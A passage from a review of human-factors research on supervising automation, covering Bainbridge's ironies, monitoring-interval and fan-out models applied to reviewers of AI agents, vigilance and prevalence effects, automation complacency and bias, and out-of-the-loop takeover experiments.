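To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators may have wanted to do this, since at one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual. Where manual periods are not possible, operators need a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training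 that person.

Bainbridge offered these as suggestions for discussion and did not test them as a set. They consist mostly of better design and more training, an approach that later authors have doubted. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take her idea that a solution can increase the problem and apply it to human factors engineering itself, which relies mainly on training, procedures, design and automation.

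### How often to look

When no alarm can monitor the system, the supervisor has to decide when to check it. Checking takes time from other work, but the longer the supervisor waits, the less reliable the last reading is as a guide to the system's current state. Sheridan had analysed this choice in 1970. In his model, the supervisor resets the controls at each check, using the best information available, and decides how long to wait before the next one. He used Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of information before anyone has it. The supervisor works out the best response to each possible reading, then averages the payoffs, weighted by how likely each reading is.

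A simpler model than Sheridan's shows the trade-off. Suppose that each look costs C, and that after a look the expected squared error in the control setting grows at a steady rate s, because the process drifts while the setting stays the same. If the supervisor looks every T minutes, the average cost per minute is

C/T + sT/2

The first term is the cost of looking and the second is the cost of stale information. Their sum is smallest when

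T = √(2C/s)

With C = 2 and s = 0.04, the best interval is 10 minutes and the loss is 0.4 per minute. Looking every 5 or 20 minutes raises the loss by a quarter, to 0.5. If a process drifts four times as fast, the supervisor needs to look only twice as often.

An operator who seldom looks at a very steady machine may therefore be acting sensibly, because s is small. To call this complacency, an observer must first show that the operator looks less often than the costs justify.

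Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people with the optimal strategy. Their participants predicted a randomly varying signal at their own pace. As in the simple model, the cost to be minimised combined the average cost of sampling with the mean squared difference between the signal and the participant's setting. People departed from the optimum in several consistent ways. For example, they were reluctant to choose a long interval even when the optimal strategy required it.

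This is the opposite of the fault Bainbridge expected, but the two are compatible. In the experiment the signal was always changing, so each look gave the participant something to do, whereas a plant operator may look many times and find nothing to do. The model also works best for gradual drift. If a pump fails suddenly, the time since the last look is a poor predictor of how wrong the last reading has become.

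### How many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor with several machines can't attend to one without neglecting the others. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can keep working. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from a curve that shows how a robot's performance falls after its user stops paying attention to it. Neglect time, NT, is the time until performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time, IT, is the time the user needs to bring it back up.

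Each machine therefore repeats a cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the user for IT of it. One machine takes up the fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the user's time, and the number of machines that would fill all of it is

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If an AI agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of review, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. At any moment, four agents are running while the reviewer deals with the fifth, which accounts for the "+ 1".

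Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, count only the machines that are making progress. They divide activity time by interaction time, and activity time includes any interaction during which the machine keeps working. A car moves while its driver steers, so the overlap is complete and the result is again NT/IT + 1. An agent that stops for its review has no overlap, and their version gives 20/5 = 4. Both versions describe the same arrangement, in which a manager supervises five agents and gets the output of four working continuously.

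A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can increase it by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach an obstacle. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take the user more time than the robot saves.

Olsen and Wood tested their version of the equation on simulated robots that searched a maze. Eight people competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. The types of robot handled obstacles differently but had the same controls, so if the equation holds, activity time divided by fan-out should be about the same for every type. Simple robots, which stopped at the first obstacle, had a fan-out of 1.46. Robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles had a fan-out of 5.11, which rose to 9.09 in a maze with fewer obstacles.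 In the first maze, the calculated interaction figure was 3.06 for the simple robots and 2.88 for the planning robots, and the differences between types were not statistically significant. The experiment tested only whether the results were consistent with the equation, because the researchers could not directly measure interaction time, most of which people spend thinking.

### Adding the time machines spend waiting

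Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the original formula gives too high a limit for unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), because a vehicle that needs help may not get it at once. It may have to queue while the operator deals with another vehicle, or the operator may not have noticed that it needs anything. They added both delays together as a waiting time, WT:

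fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

The vehicle also waits while the operator works on its problem, but IT already includes that delay. In the agent example, 3 minutes of waiting reduces the fan-out to 20/(5 + 3) + 1 = 3.5, so in practice the reviewer can handle three agents.

The original formula follows from a simple budget of the operator's time, but this one does not. A reviewer who has not noticed that an agent needs help is not spending time on it. While an agent waits in a queue, the reviewer is busy with another agent, and the formula already counts that review. Cummings and Mitchell put waiting time in the denominator because it should have gone into the interaction, and they describe the result as a more conservative upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

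Research on operator workload suggests a similar limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four agents would occupy the reviewer for 20 minutes out of every 25, or 80% of the time, and three would take 60%.

### A test with four simulated aircraft

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a UAV in service. The aircraft followed planned routes to targets with deadlines, and the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13.

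The participants used four versions of the scheduling display, with three people on each. One was a table of times and another was a graphical timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods and recommendations for avoiding them. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on the condensed scale of automation.

| Kind of wait | How the researchers identified it | Mean |
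|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting an aircraft with a problem to sending a solution | 81.5 seconds |
| Queue | Two or more aircraft needed attention, and the operator went straight from one to the next | 35.0 seconds |
| Unnoticed | An aircraft needed attention and the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 seconds |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including the waits reduced the calculated fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was 36% even when the computer did the arming and firing. The display with recommendations worked badly under pressure. Operators became preoccupied with perfecting the schedule while aircraft that needed them waited, and accepting one recommendation sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere.

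The experiment gives good reason to include unnoticed problems in any estimate of capacity, but its percentages are less reliable. Every participant supervised four aircraft, so the researchers calculated the capacities and did not observe how performance changed with more or fewer. The difference between displays in unnoticed waiting was not statistically significant overall, which is unsurprising with three people per display, although the effect of extra replanning was significant. The researchers used mouse clicks to judge whether someone had noticed a problem, so they would have counted a person who had seen it and was thinking about it before selecting the aircraft as not noticing. The simulation also compressed a mission of several hours into half an hour, which removed most of the long uneventful periods in which Bainbridge expected attention to fail.

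### Assumptions that can fail

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but it can grow with the number of machines. When Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot so that each person could run more of them, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44 and the calculated interaction effort rose from 2.53 to 3.51. They attributed the increase in effort to the work of deciding which robot to help next and remembering what it was doing. A reviewer with five agents may therefore need more than 5 minutes for each.

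Neglect time depends on the user as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood at first measured how long each robot could run alone, but this overestimated neglect time in practice. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they often gave it short, safe goals because they did not trust it with longer ones.

The fan-out calculation also assumes that the machines need help at different times. If the five agents in the example all finish together, the last one waits 20 minutes for its review. Real requests arrive unevenly, and some are false alarms. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object that the standard model assumes an operator who switches neatly from one robot to the next and never responds to a false alarm. If each agent raises one false alarm per cycle that takes 2 minutes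 to dismiss, the operator's time per agent rises from 5 minutes to 7 and the fan-out falls to about 3.9.

The formula also omits m. It assumes that each interaction restores the machine to acceptable performance, however short it is. Cutting each review to 2.5 minutes therefore raises the calculated fan-out from 5 to 9, even if the reviewer then misses errors.

The most important assumption is that the supervisor notices when neglect time has run out. This is reasonable for a robot that stops at an obstacle or an agent that stops to ask a question, but not for a machine that goes wrong and keeps working. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that is quickly getting closer to its target while driving into a dead end, so its progress looks good just when it most needs help. The wait for help then lasts until the supervisor happens to look. If the reviewer in the earlier example checks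 each agent once an hour, a fault that gives no signal will go unnoticed for 30 minutes on average, and the fan-out falls to 20/(5 + 30) + 1, or about 1.6.

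## Laboratory experiments on vigilance and trust in reliable automation

Bainbridge expected people to be poor at watching for rare faults, while the fan-out formula assumes that they notice every machine that needs help. Experimenters have been measuring how well people notice such problems since the 1940s. In some experiments, people watch a display and report rare signals. In others, they work with an automatic system that is usually right, and the experimenters record how often they catch its mistakes. People miss a lot of signals and mistakes in these experiments, but partly for different reasons, so a remedy that works in one kind of experiment may not work in the other.

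### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a report on tank crews, they missed more and more submarines as a watch went on, although they had extensive training and strong reasons to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

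Mackworth published his results in 1948. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's apparatus as a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally it took two steps at once, and participants had to report these double steps. Each half hour had twelve double steps in the first 20 minutes and none in the last ten. A two-hour session contained 48 double steps, or about one in every 150 movements.

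Observers detected about 84% of the signals in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Observers missed about 16% of signals even in the first half-hour, when they were fresh, and 26% in the second. That is an increase of more than half in the errors that cause harm.

A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another version, participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for it made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply when it arrived. Shalev describes the message as motivating, whereas Klein and Feltmate (2025) credit the interruption in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research. The call both motivated and interrupted participants, so either could explain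 the improvement. In a third version, Mackworth told participants to be especially alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone. This made no difference, which favours the interruption explanation.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies with simple visual signals and was less impressed by the vigilance decrement. When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the decrement was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, produced a larger decrement, which Teichner attributed to the additional effect of eye fatigue. He considered none of the studies fully acceptable. Most gave participants little practice, and few properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. Many also averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the period when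 performance changed fastest.

### Two reasons for missing a signal

An observer who misses a double step may not have perceived it, or may have half-noticed it and decided not to report it. The hit rate, the share of signals reported, can't distinguish these cases, so signal detection theory also uses the false-alarm rate, the share of non-signals reported as signals.

According to the theory, every event leaves the observer with an impression that varies in strength. Signals produce stronger impressions on average, but some non-signals look more like signals than some real ones do. The observer reports a signal whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of impression follow normal curves with the same spread, then

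d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and c is the position of the criterion. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. A criterion of 0 lies halfway between the two averages, and a higher value is stricter.

Suppose that an observer starts with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and that an hour later the hit rate is 69%:

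| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| An hour later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| An hour later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

An observer with a stricter criterion wants more evidence before reporting a signal but can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before. Lower sensitivity means the observer has become worse at telling them apart. A supervisor could deal with a strict criterion by changing the instructions or the penalty for a false alarm, but neither change would restore lost sensitivity. For that, the observer may need a break or a clearer display.

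Many researchers still report only detection rates, a practice that *Beyond detection rate* criticises for obscuring the difference.

### Whether sensitivity really falls

The first experimenters to apply signal detection theory to vigilance disagreed about why performance changed over time. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the change to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's experiments, so there was no decrement to explain.

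In the late 1970s, Parasuraman tried to reconcile the results by proposing that sensitivity falls only when events come in quick succession and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. Listeners need such a standard to notice that a tone is slightly louder than usual, but not to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, because everything they need is present at once. He tested both tasks at 15 and 30 events per minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, which suggests a stricter criterion, but sensitivity (d′) declined only for the loudness task at the faster rate.

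*Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See and colleagues, 1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 later studies. The effect size for each condition was the drop in sensitivity from the start to the end of the watch, divided by a measure of random variation. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, and the average effect was 0.71. Fast tasks in which people compared a physical signal, such as loudness, with a remembered standard averaged 0.72. Slow tasks that used a physical signal and presented everything to be compared at once averaged 0.91, although Parasuraman would have expected no loss there. That average is uncertain because it came from only seven conditions, but the analysis as a whole suggested that sensitivity loss was much more common than he had thought.

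Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and found that sensitivity (d′) fell by about 20% in those that showed a significant decline. An effect of 0.71 doesn't mean a 71% loss of sensitivity.

Thomson and colleagues (2016), in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks*, objected that much of the measured loss of sensitivity may be an artefact. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but people make almost no false alarms in an easy task. Suppose an observer's true false-alarm rate is 0.13% and each half of a session contains 200 non-signals. The researcher will probably count no false alarms in either half. Because z(0) is infinite, the researcher has to substitute a small rate, such as 0.25%, for both halves. If a stricter criterion lowers hits from 84% in the first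 half to 69% in the second, the calculated d′ falls from about 3.8 to 3.3, even though true sensitivity has not changed.

To get around this floor effect, Thomson and colleagues asked people to report words for four-legged animals and, for one group, included occasional words for other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they used all responses, but not when they compared only the targets with the similar words. The criterion still became stricter in that comparison. Fraulini and colleagues replied that the critique had theoretical and methodological problems and ignored much of the earlier literature. Klein and Feltmate agree that it left out earlier work. The floor effect can't explain the older experiments in which people made plenty of false alarms and d′ still fell.

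More recent analyses add a third possibility, the lapse, in which a person is not attending at all and would miss even an obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied the strength of the signal and compared detection early and late in the watch. A stricter criterion mostly causes people to miss weak signals, while lapses cause them to miss strong ones too. They found evidence for lapses, a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. But according to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, later studies with the same method supported only lapses and a stricter criterion. In one case, a large data set that had earlier shown lower sensitivity showed lapses instead when it was reanalyzed with the new method.

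The stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported cause, but the experiments themselves may partly produce it. Participants usually practise with frequent signals and then begin a watch in which signals are rare. If they start by expecting too many signals, they will report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig's analysis of 30 studies supported this explanation. An operator who already knows how rare faults are might change less during a shift, but would have a strict criterion from the start.

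### Overload and underload

Researchers also disagree about whether watching for rare signals demands too much of people or too little. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) defend the overload explanation, according to which making one judgment after another without rest uses up attention faster than it can recover. According to the underload explanation, the task is so monotonous that people stop engaging with it and think about something else.

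Several results described in *Vigilance and Target Detection* favour the overload explanation. People detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which prevents them from resting in between. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect the target almost automatically, and found no vigilance decrement afterwards.

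Other results fit the underload explanation better. Adams and colleagues used complex displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal could appear, and found little or no decrement over several hours, although people still missed signals. However, Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays at once and found a decline from the first signal. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demands helped only up to a low level, beyond which the decrement returned.

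According to a compromise theory called resource control, people keep the same amount of attention throughout a task but gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it goes to mind wandering. Klein and Feltmate think several causes operate together, to different degrees in different tasks. This makes it hard to choose a remedy without testing it, because extra work might help a bored operator but hinder an overloaded one.

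Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, questions whether the vigilance decrement is a natural limit. He argues that researchers partly create it by forcing people to monitor something they would not choose to watch. Many operators also have to watch what their employer tells them to, so the decrement is still relevant to supervisory control. But his argument gives designers a reason to change the job before blaming the operator.

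### Rare targets in visual search

Signals in vigilance experiments usually last only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a baggage X-ray or mammogram stays on the screen until the person moves on. Brief inattention should therefore matter less, but people also miss rare targets in images they can inspect for as long as they like.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, used an artificial baggage-screening task and varied prevalence, the share of images that contained a target:

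| Prevalence | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect. Other experimenters have found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as in volunteers, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In North American breast screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, a lower prevalence than any in the table.

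Part of the effect may be a reasonable response to rarity. Suppose that an observer with a d′ of 2 sees targets in 1% of images and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The best criterion is

c = ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.3

because non-targets outnumber targets by 99 to 1. With this criterion the observer almost never raises a false alarm, but misses about 90% of the targets. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 0 and the observer misses only 16%. A high miss rate therefore doesn't show by itself that an inspector is careless. The inspector may be treating false alarms as too costly, perhaps because colleagues complain about every delay they cause. The same reasoning could apply to someone who approves an AI agent's commands, few of which are dangerous.

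People also miss rare targets for reasons other than a change in criterion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people can answer "absent" so often that it becomes a habit and they do it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and measured how often their minds wandered. As their title indicates, they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. Their lower prevalence was ten times the 1% that Wolfe and colleagues used, so mind wandering may account for a different share of misses when targets are very rare.

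The effect has been hard to remove. In seven later experiments described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried, among other things, pairing searchers, forcing them to respond more slowly and adding common targets to the search. The only method that increased detection of rare targets was short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer. It also increased false alarms, as would be expected if searchers had adopted a looser criterion for reporting a target.

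Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although prevalence still affected performance more than reward did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation helped, as did misleading people about their performance. An employer would find it hard to defend misleading staff, who might stop believing any feedback once they found out.

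Another approach is to insert known targets among the real images so that targets seem more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this works, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen every image. A second reader is expensive, but a clinic that already employs one would have little reason to insert known targets based on that comparison.

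### Complacency with a system that is usually right

Automated systems often check for faults alongside the people supervising them, and if a system is usually right, its supervisor has a reason to check less. Researchers call it automation complacency when a person monitors less than the situation requires and so misses failures or responds too late. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement because complacency depends on what people believe about the system and not only on how long they have been watching.

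*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation. An automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and the participant had to step in whenever it missed one. Some participants had only this task, while others also had to keep a cursor on a moving target and manage the fuel supply by hand.

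For some participants the automation caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The participants caught the following shares of the faults that the automation missed:

| Work | Constant reliability | Varying reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Engine monitoring with two manual tasks | About 33% | About 82% |
| Engine monitoring only | High | High |

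The difference between constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. People who had only the gauges to watch did well under either condition, so the faults were not too hard to see. Participants with other work seem to have shifted their attention away from the gauges once the automation had proved predictable.

Sheridan's sampling model could justify this use of attention, since the tracking task needed constant correction and the gauges usually didn't. The justification is weaker for the participants whose automation missed nearly half of all faults.

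The effect of reliability is less clear. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people who monitored by hand. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports an experiment with 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory, whose minds didn't wander more when the automation was more reliable. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result is a reason not to treat complacency and mind wandering as the same thing.

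### Automation bias

Some automation recommends actions as well as monitoring. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such recommendations, or on their absence, against other available evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to respond to a problem because the automation did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested students on a simulated flight task. Some students had gauges and an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the gauges. The researchers told participants that the gauges were always correct. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded only 59% of the time, while people without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended an action that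 the gauges contradicted, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

The omission figures cover only the events that the aid missed, so they don't show that people would be better off without it. If the aid reports a share r of all events, and its users act on every correct report, they miss (1 − r) × 41% of events overall. This is less than the 3% missed without an aid if r is above about 93%. An aid that reports 95% of events would therefore reduce total omissions to about 2%, even though its users are much worse at catching the rest. Commission errors are another disadvantage of the aid, because a person without one receives no false recommendations.

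Experienced people make these errors too. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews a simulator study in which every pilot who received a false automated warning shut down the engine it indicated. The same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce the engine's power. This is a reason to distrust surveys in which operators describe how they would respond to a faulty recommendation.

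Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. The overlap is clearest for errors of omission. If a monitoring aid fails to signal a fault and its user misses it by not looking at the gauges, a researcher can describe the error as complacency or as bias. Errors of commission are more varied. Some people never check the contradictory evidence, while others look at it but give it too little weight, so more frequent checking would help the first group more.

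Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested the link between complacency (checking an aid's advice too little) and commission errors (following advice that is wrong) in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Twenty-four participants used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process, and the researchers recorded how much of the relevant information each person inspected before accepting the aid's advice. Most inspected too little. Those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least, but not everyone who checked too little made this mistake. Complacency therefore seems to make commission errors possible but doesn't always lead to them.

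### From the laboratory to the job

Most of these experiments lasted two hours or less, and many participants were students who had first seen the task that day. Professionals have more skill and more to lose, so they may be less complacent. But an experimenter has to produce failures often enough to count them, while *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions real systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. Someone who has relied on such a system for years may trust it far more than a student trusts one that missed several faults in one session. It is therefore unclear whether these experiments overstate or understate complacency at work.

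The limited evidence from professionals suggests that experience reduces complacency but does not eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a study in which pilots with about 440 flying hours caught more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups showed complacency. In another experiment they review, experienced air traffic controllers worked with a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict near the end of the session, fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device.

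Artificial signals are another problem. A double step has one meaning and requires one response, whereas a real fault may appear as several slightly unusual readings. Experiments with only one task also leave out the competition for attention that produced complacency in the 1993 study. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* acknowledges this limit in its vessel-classification task and suggests that busy operators may stop updating their opinion of a system and rely on their earlier one. Studies of inattentive drivers on real roads avoid some of these problems, but researchers have less control over what the driver sees.

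### Tested countermeasures

Rest breaks, interruptions and feedback are the longest-established ways to reduce the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Caffeine and other stimulants can also delay the decrement. These measures keep people attentive, but they don't necessarily direct attention to a machine they already trust.

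The most promising measure against complacency is to return the automated task to the operator for a short time, which resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 experiment. After participants had spent 40 minutes with the automation and caught few of its failures, some had to monitor the engine by hand for ten minutes. They caught significantly more failures after the automation took over again. The sessions ended soon afterwards, so the experiment didn't establish how often operators would need to repeat this.

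Varying the automation's reliability also improved detection in the 1993 experiment, but designers can hardly make a safety system less reliable on purpose. Showing people failures in training is more practical. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants who had experienced rare failures during training checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though not completely.

Skitka and her colleagues tested several remedies for automation bias. People who knew they would be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Training about the bias itself reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Pairs were no better than individuals at noticing events that the aid had missed. An organisation that adds a second reviewer to an automated process should therefore check that the two reviewers examine the evidence separately,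 because a pair who both wait for alerts from the same aid may add little protection.

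## Laboratory experiments on operators who must take over

A supervisor who notices that an automatic system has failed must still work out the state of the process, decide what to do and do it, often by hand and after a long period of watching. Researchers call people's poorer performance in this position the out-of-the-loop problem. A presentation by SA Technologies, the consulting firm of the engineer Mica Endsley, divides the problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state. The experiments on vigilance and complacency mostly concern detection. Other experiments have measured how well people take over from a machine.

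### Situation awareness and its measurement

In the late 1980s Endsley proposed a definition of situation awareness with three levels:

- Level 1: perceiving the relevant facts
- Level 2: understanding what they mean for the task
- Level 3: anticipating what will happen next

For example, a plant operator is at level 1 when they see that the pressure in a tank is falling, at level 2 when they realise that a relief valve has stuck open, and at level 3 when they expect a pump to shut down in ten minutes.

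Endsley also developed the best-known way to measure situation awareness. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the displays and asks questions such as whether the pressure is rising or falling and what will happen if nobody acts. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. This is better than asking people how aware they feel, since someone who has missed something important doesn't know it.

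The method's drawback is that it tests memory. An operator who has forgotten the pressure but knows which gauge shows it gets no credit. Some researchers consider knowing where to look a part of situation awareness, so they leave the displays on and measure how long operators take to answer. Professional crews in full-scale simulators often dislike interruptions, so researchers may ask their questions only at the end of a scenario. By then, the crew has had time to work out what happened.

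### Controlling a system and watching it

Around 1980, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel compared people who controlled a moving cursor by hand with people who watched an autopilot do it. The experimenters occasionally changed how the system responded to its controls, and participants had to report the change. Those controlling the cursor detected the changes faster than those watching, even though they had more to do.

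Wickens and Kessel attributed the difference to what a controller feels through the hand. Someone holding the control stick feels that the usual correction no longer works, while someone monitoring has only the display. Each correction also tests the system, because the controller expects a particular response. In a later experiment, people who had practised manual control before monitoring an autopilot detected its failures better than people who had only monitored. This suggests that manual practice gave them a better mental model of the system, and it supports Bainbridge's claim that people learn how a process behaves largely by acting on it.

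The tracking task favoured the controllers, since a person holding the stick can feel a change in how the system responds. A nurse who supervises an infusion pump gets no such cue when the pump delivers the wrong dose. Wickens and Kessel also compared only full control with no control, so their results don't show whether partial control would give part of the advantage.

### Comparing levels of automation

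Endsley and Kiris (1995) examined the middle of the range in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The experiment had five conditions:

| Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing the system's recommendations |
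| Consensual | The system, if the person agrees |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person vetoes its choice |
| Full automation | The system alone |

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide without it. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended on how much control the person had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. People who had worked with full automation, and had read the display without having to use it, perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well.

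Onnasch and colleagues later included this experiment in their meta-analysis and found no consistent relation between automation and workload in it, so the slower decisions probably don't reflect a difference in how hard people had been working. The delay that Endsley and Kiris report matters more in some jobs than in others. A few extra seconds rarely matter to someone choosing a route but may matter a great deal to a pilot near the ground.

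In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber compared all ten levels of their taxonomy, again with several failures of the automation. Under normal conditions, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but after a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. When the computer selected the action, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher, but performance improved only slightly. When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. One plausible reason is that people spent time comparing their own options with the computer's.

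Awareness was better when the computer made the choice, but recovery was worse when the computer carried out the actions. These results don't fit a simple account in which automation lowers awareness and low awareness causes poor recovery. A person can understand a situation and still be out of practice at acting on it. The recovery finding depends mostly on three of the ten levels (manual control, action support and shared control), the only ones in which the person has any part in carrying out the actions. The experiment also had only thirty participants, which gave it little statistical power to distinguish between the ten levels.

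### The claimed trade-off

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to test what Wickens had named the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to this hypothesis, more automation improves performance while it works and makes performance worse when it fails. The example that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give is a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. A highly automated version should make surgery faster and more accurate, but an error in it should also do more damage than an error in a simpler version. ("DOA" in the title means degree of automation.)

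Onnasch and colleagues ranked one system as more automated than another if it had a higher level of automation at the same stage, automated a later stage, or automated more stages. This rule doesn't rank some pairs, such as a system that fully automates the analysis of information and one that offers a little help with decisions. None of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

They then calculated a rank correlation between automation and each outcome, separately for every experiment, and averaged the results:

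| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on that task by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as participants rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

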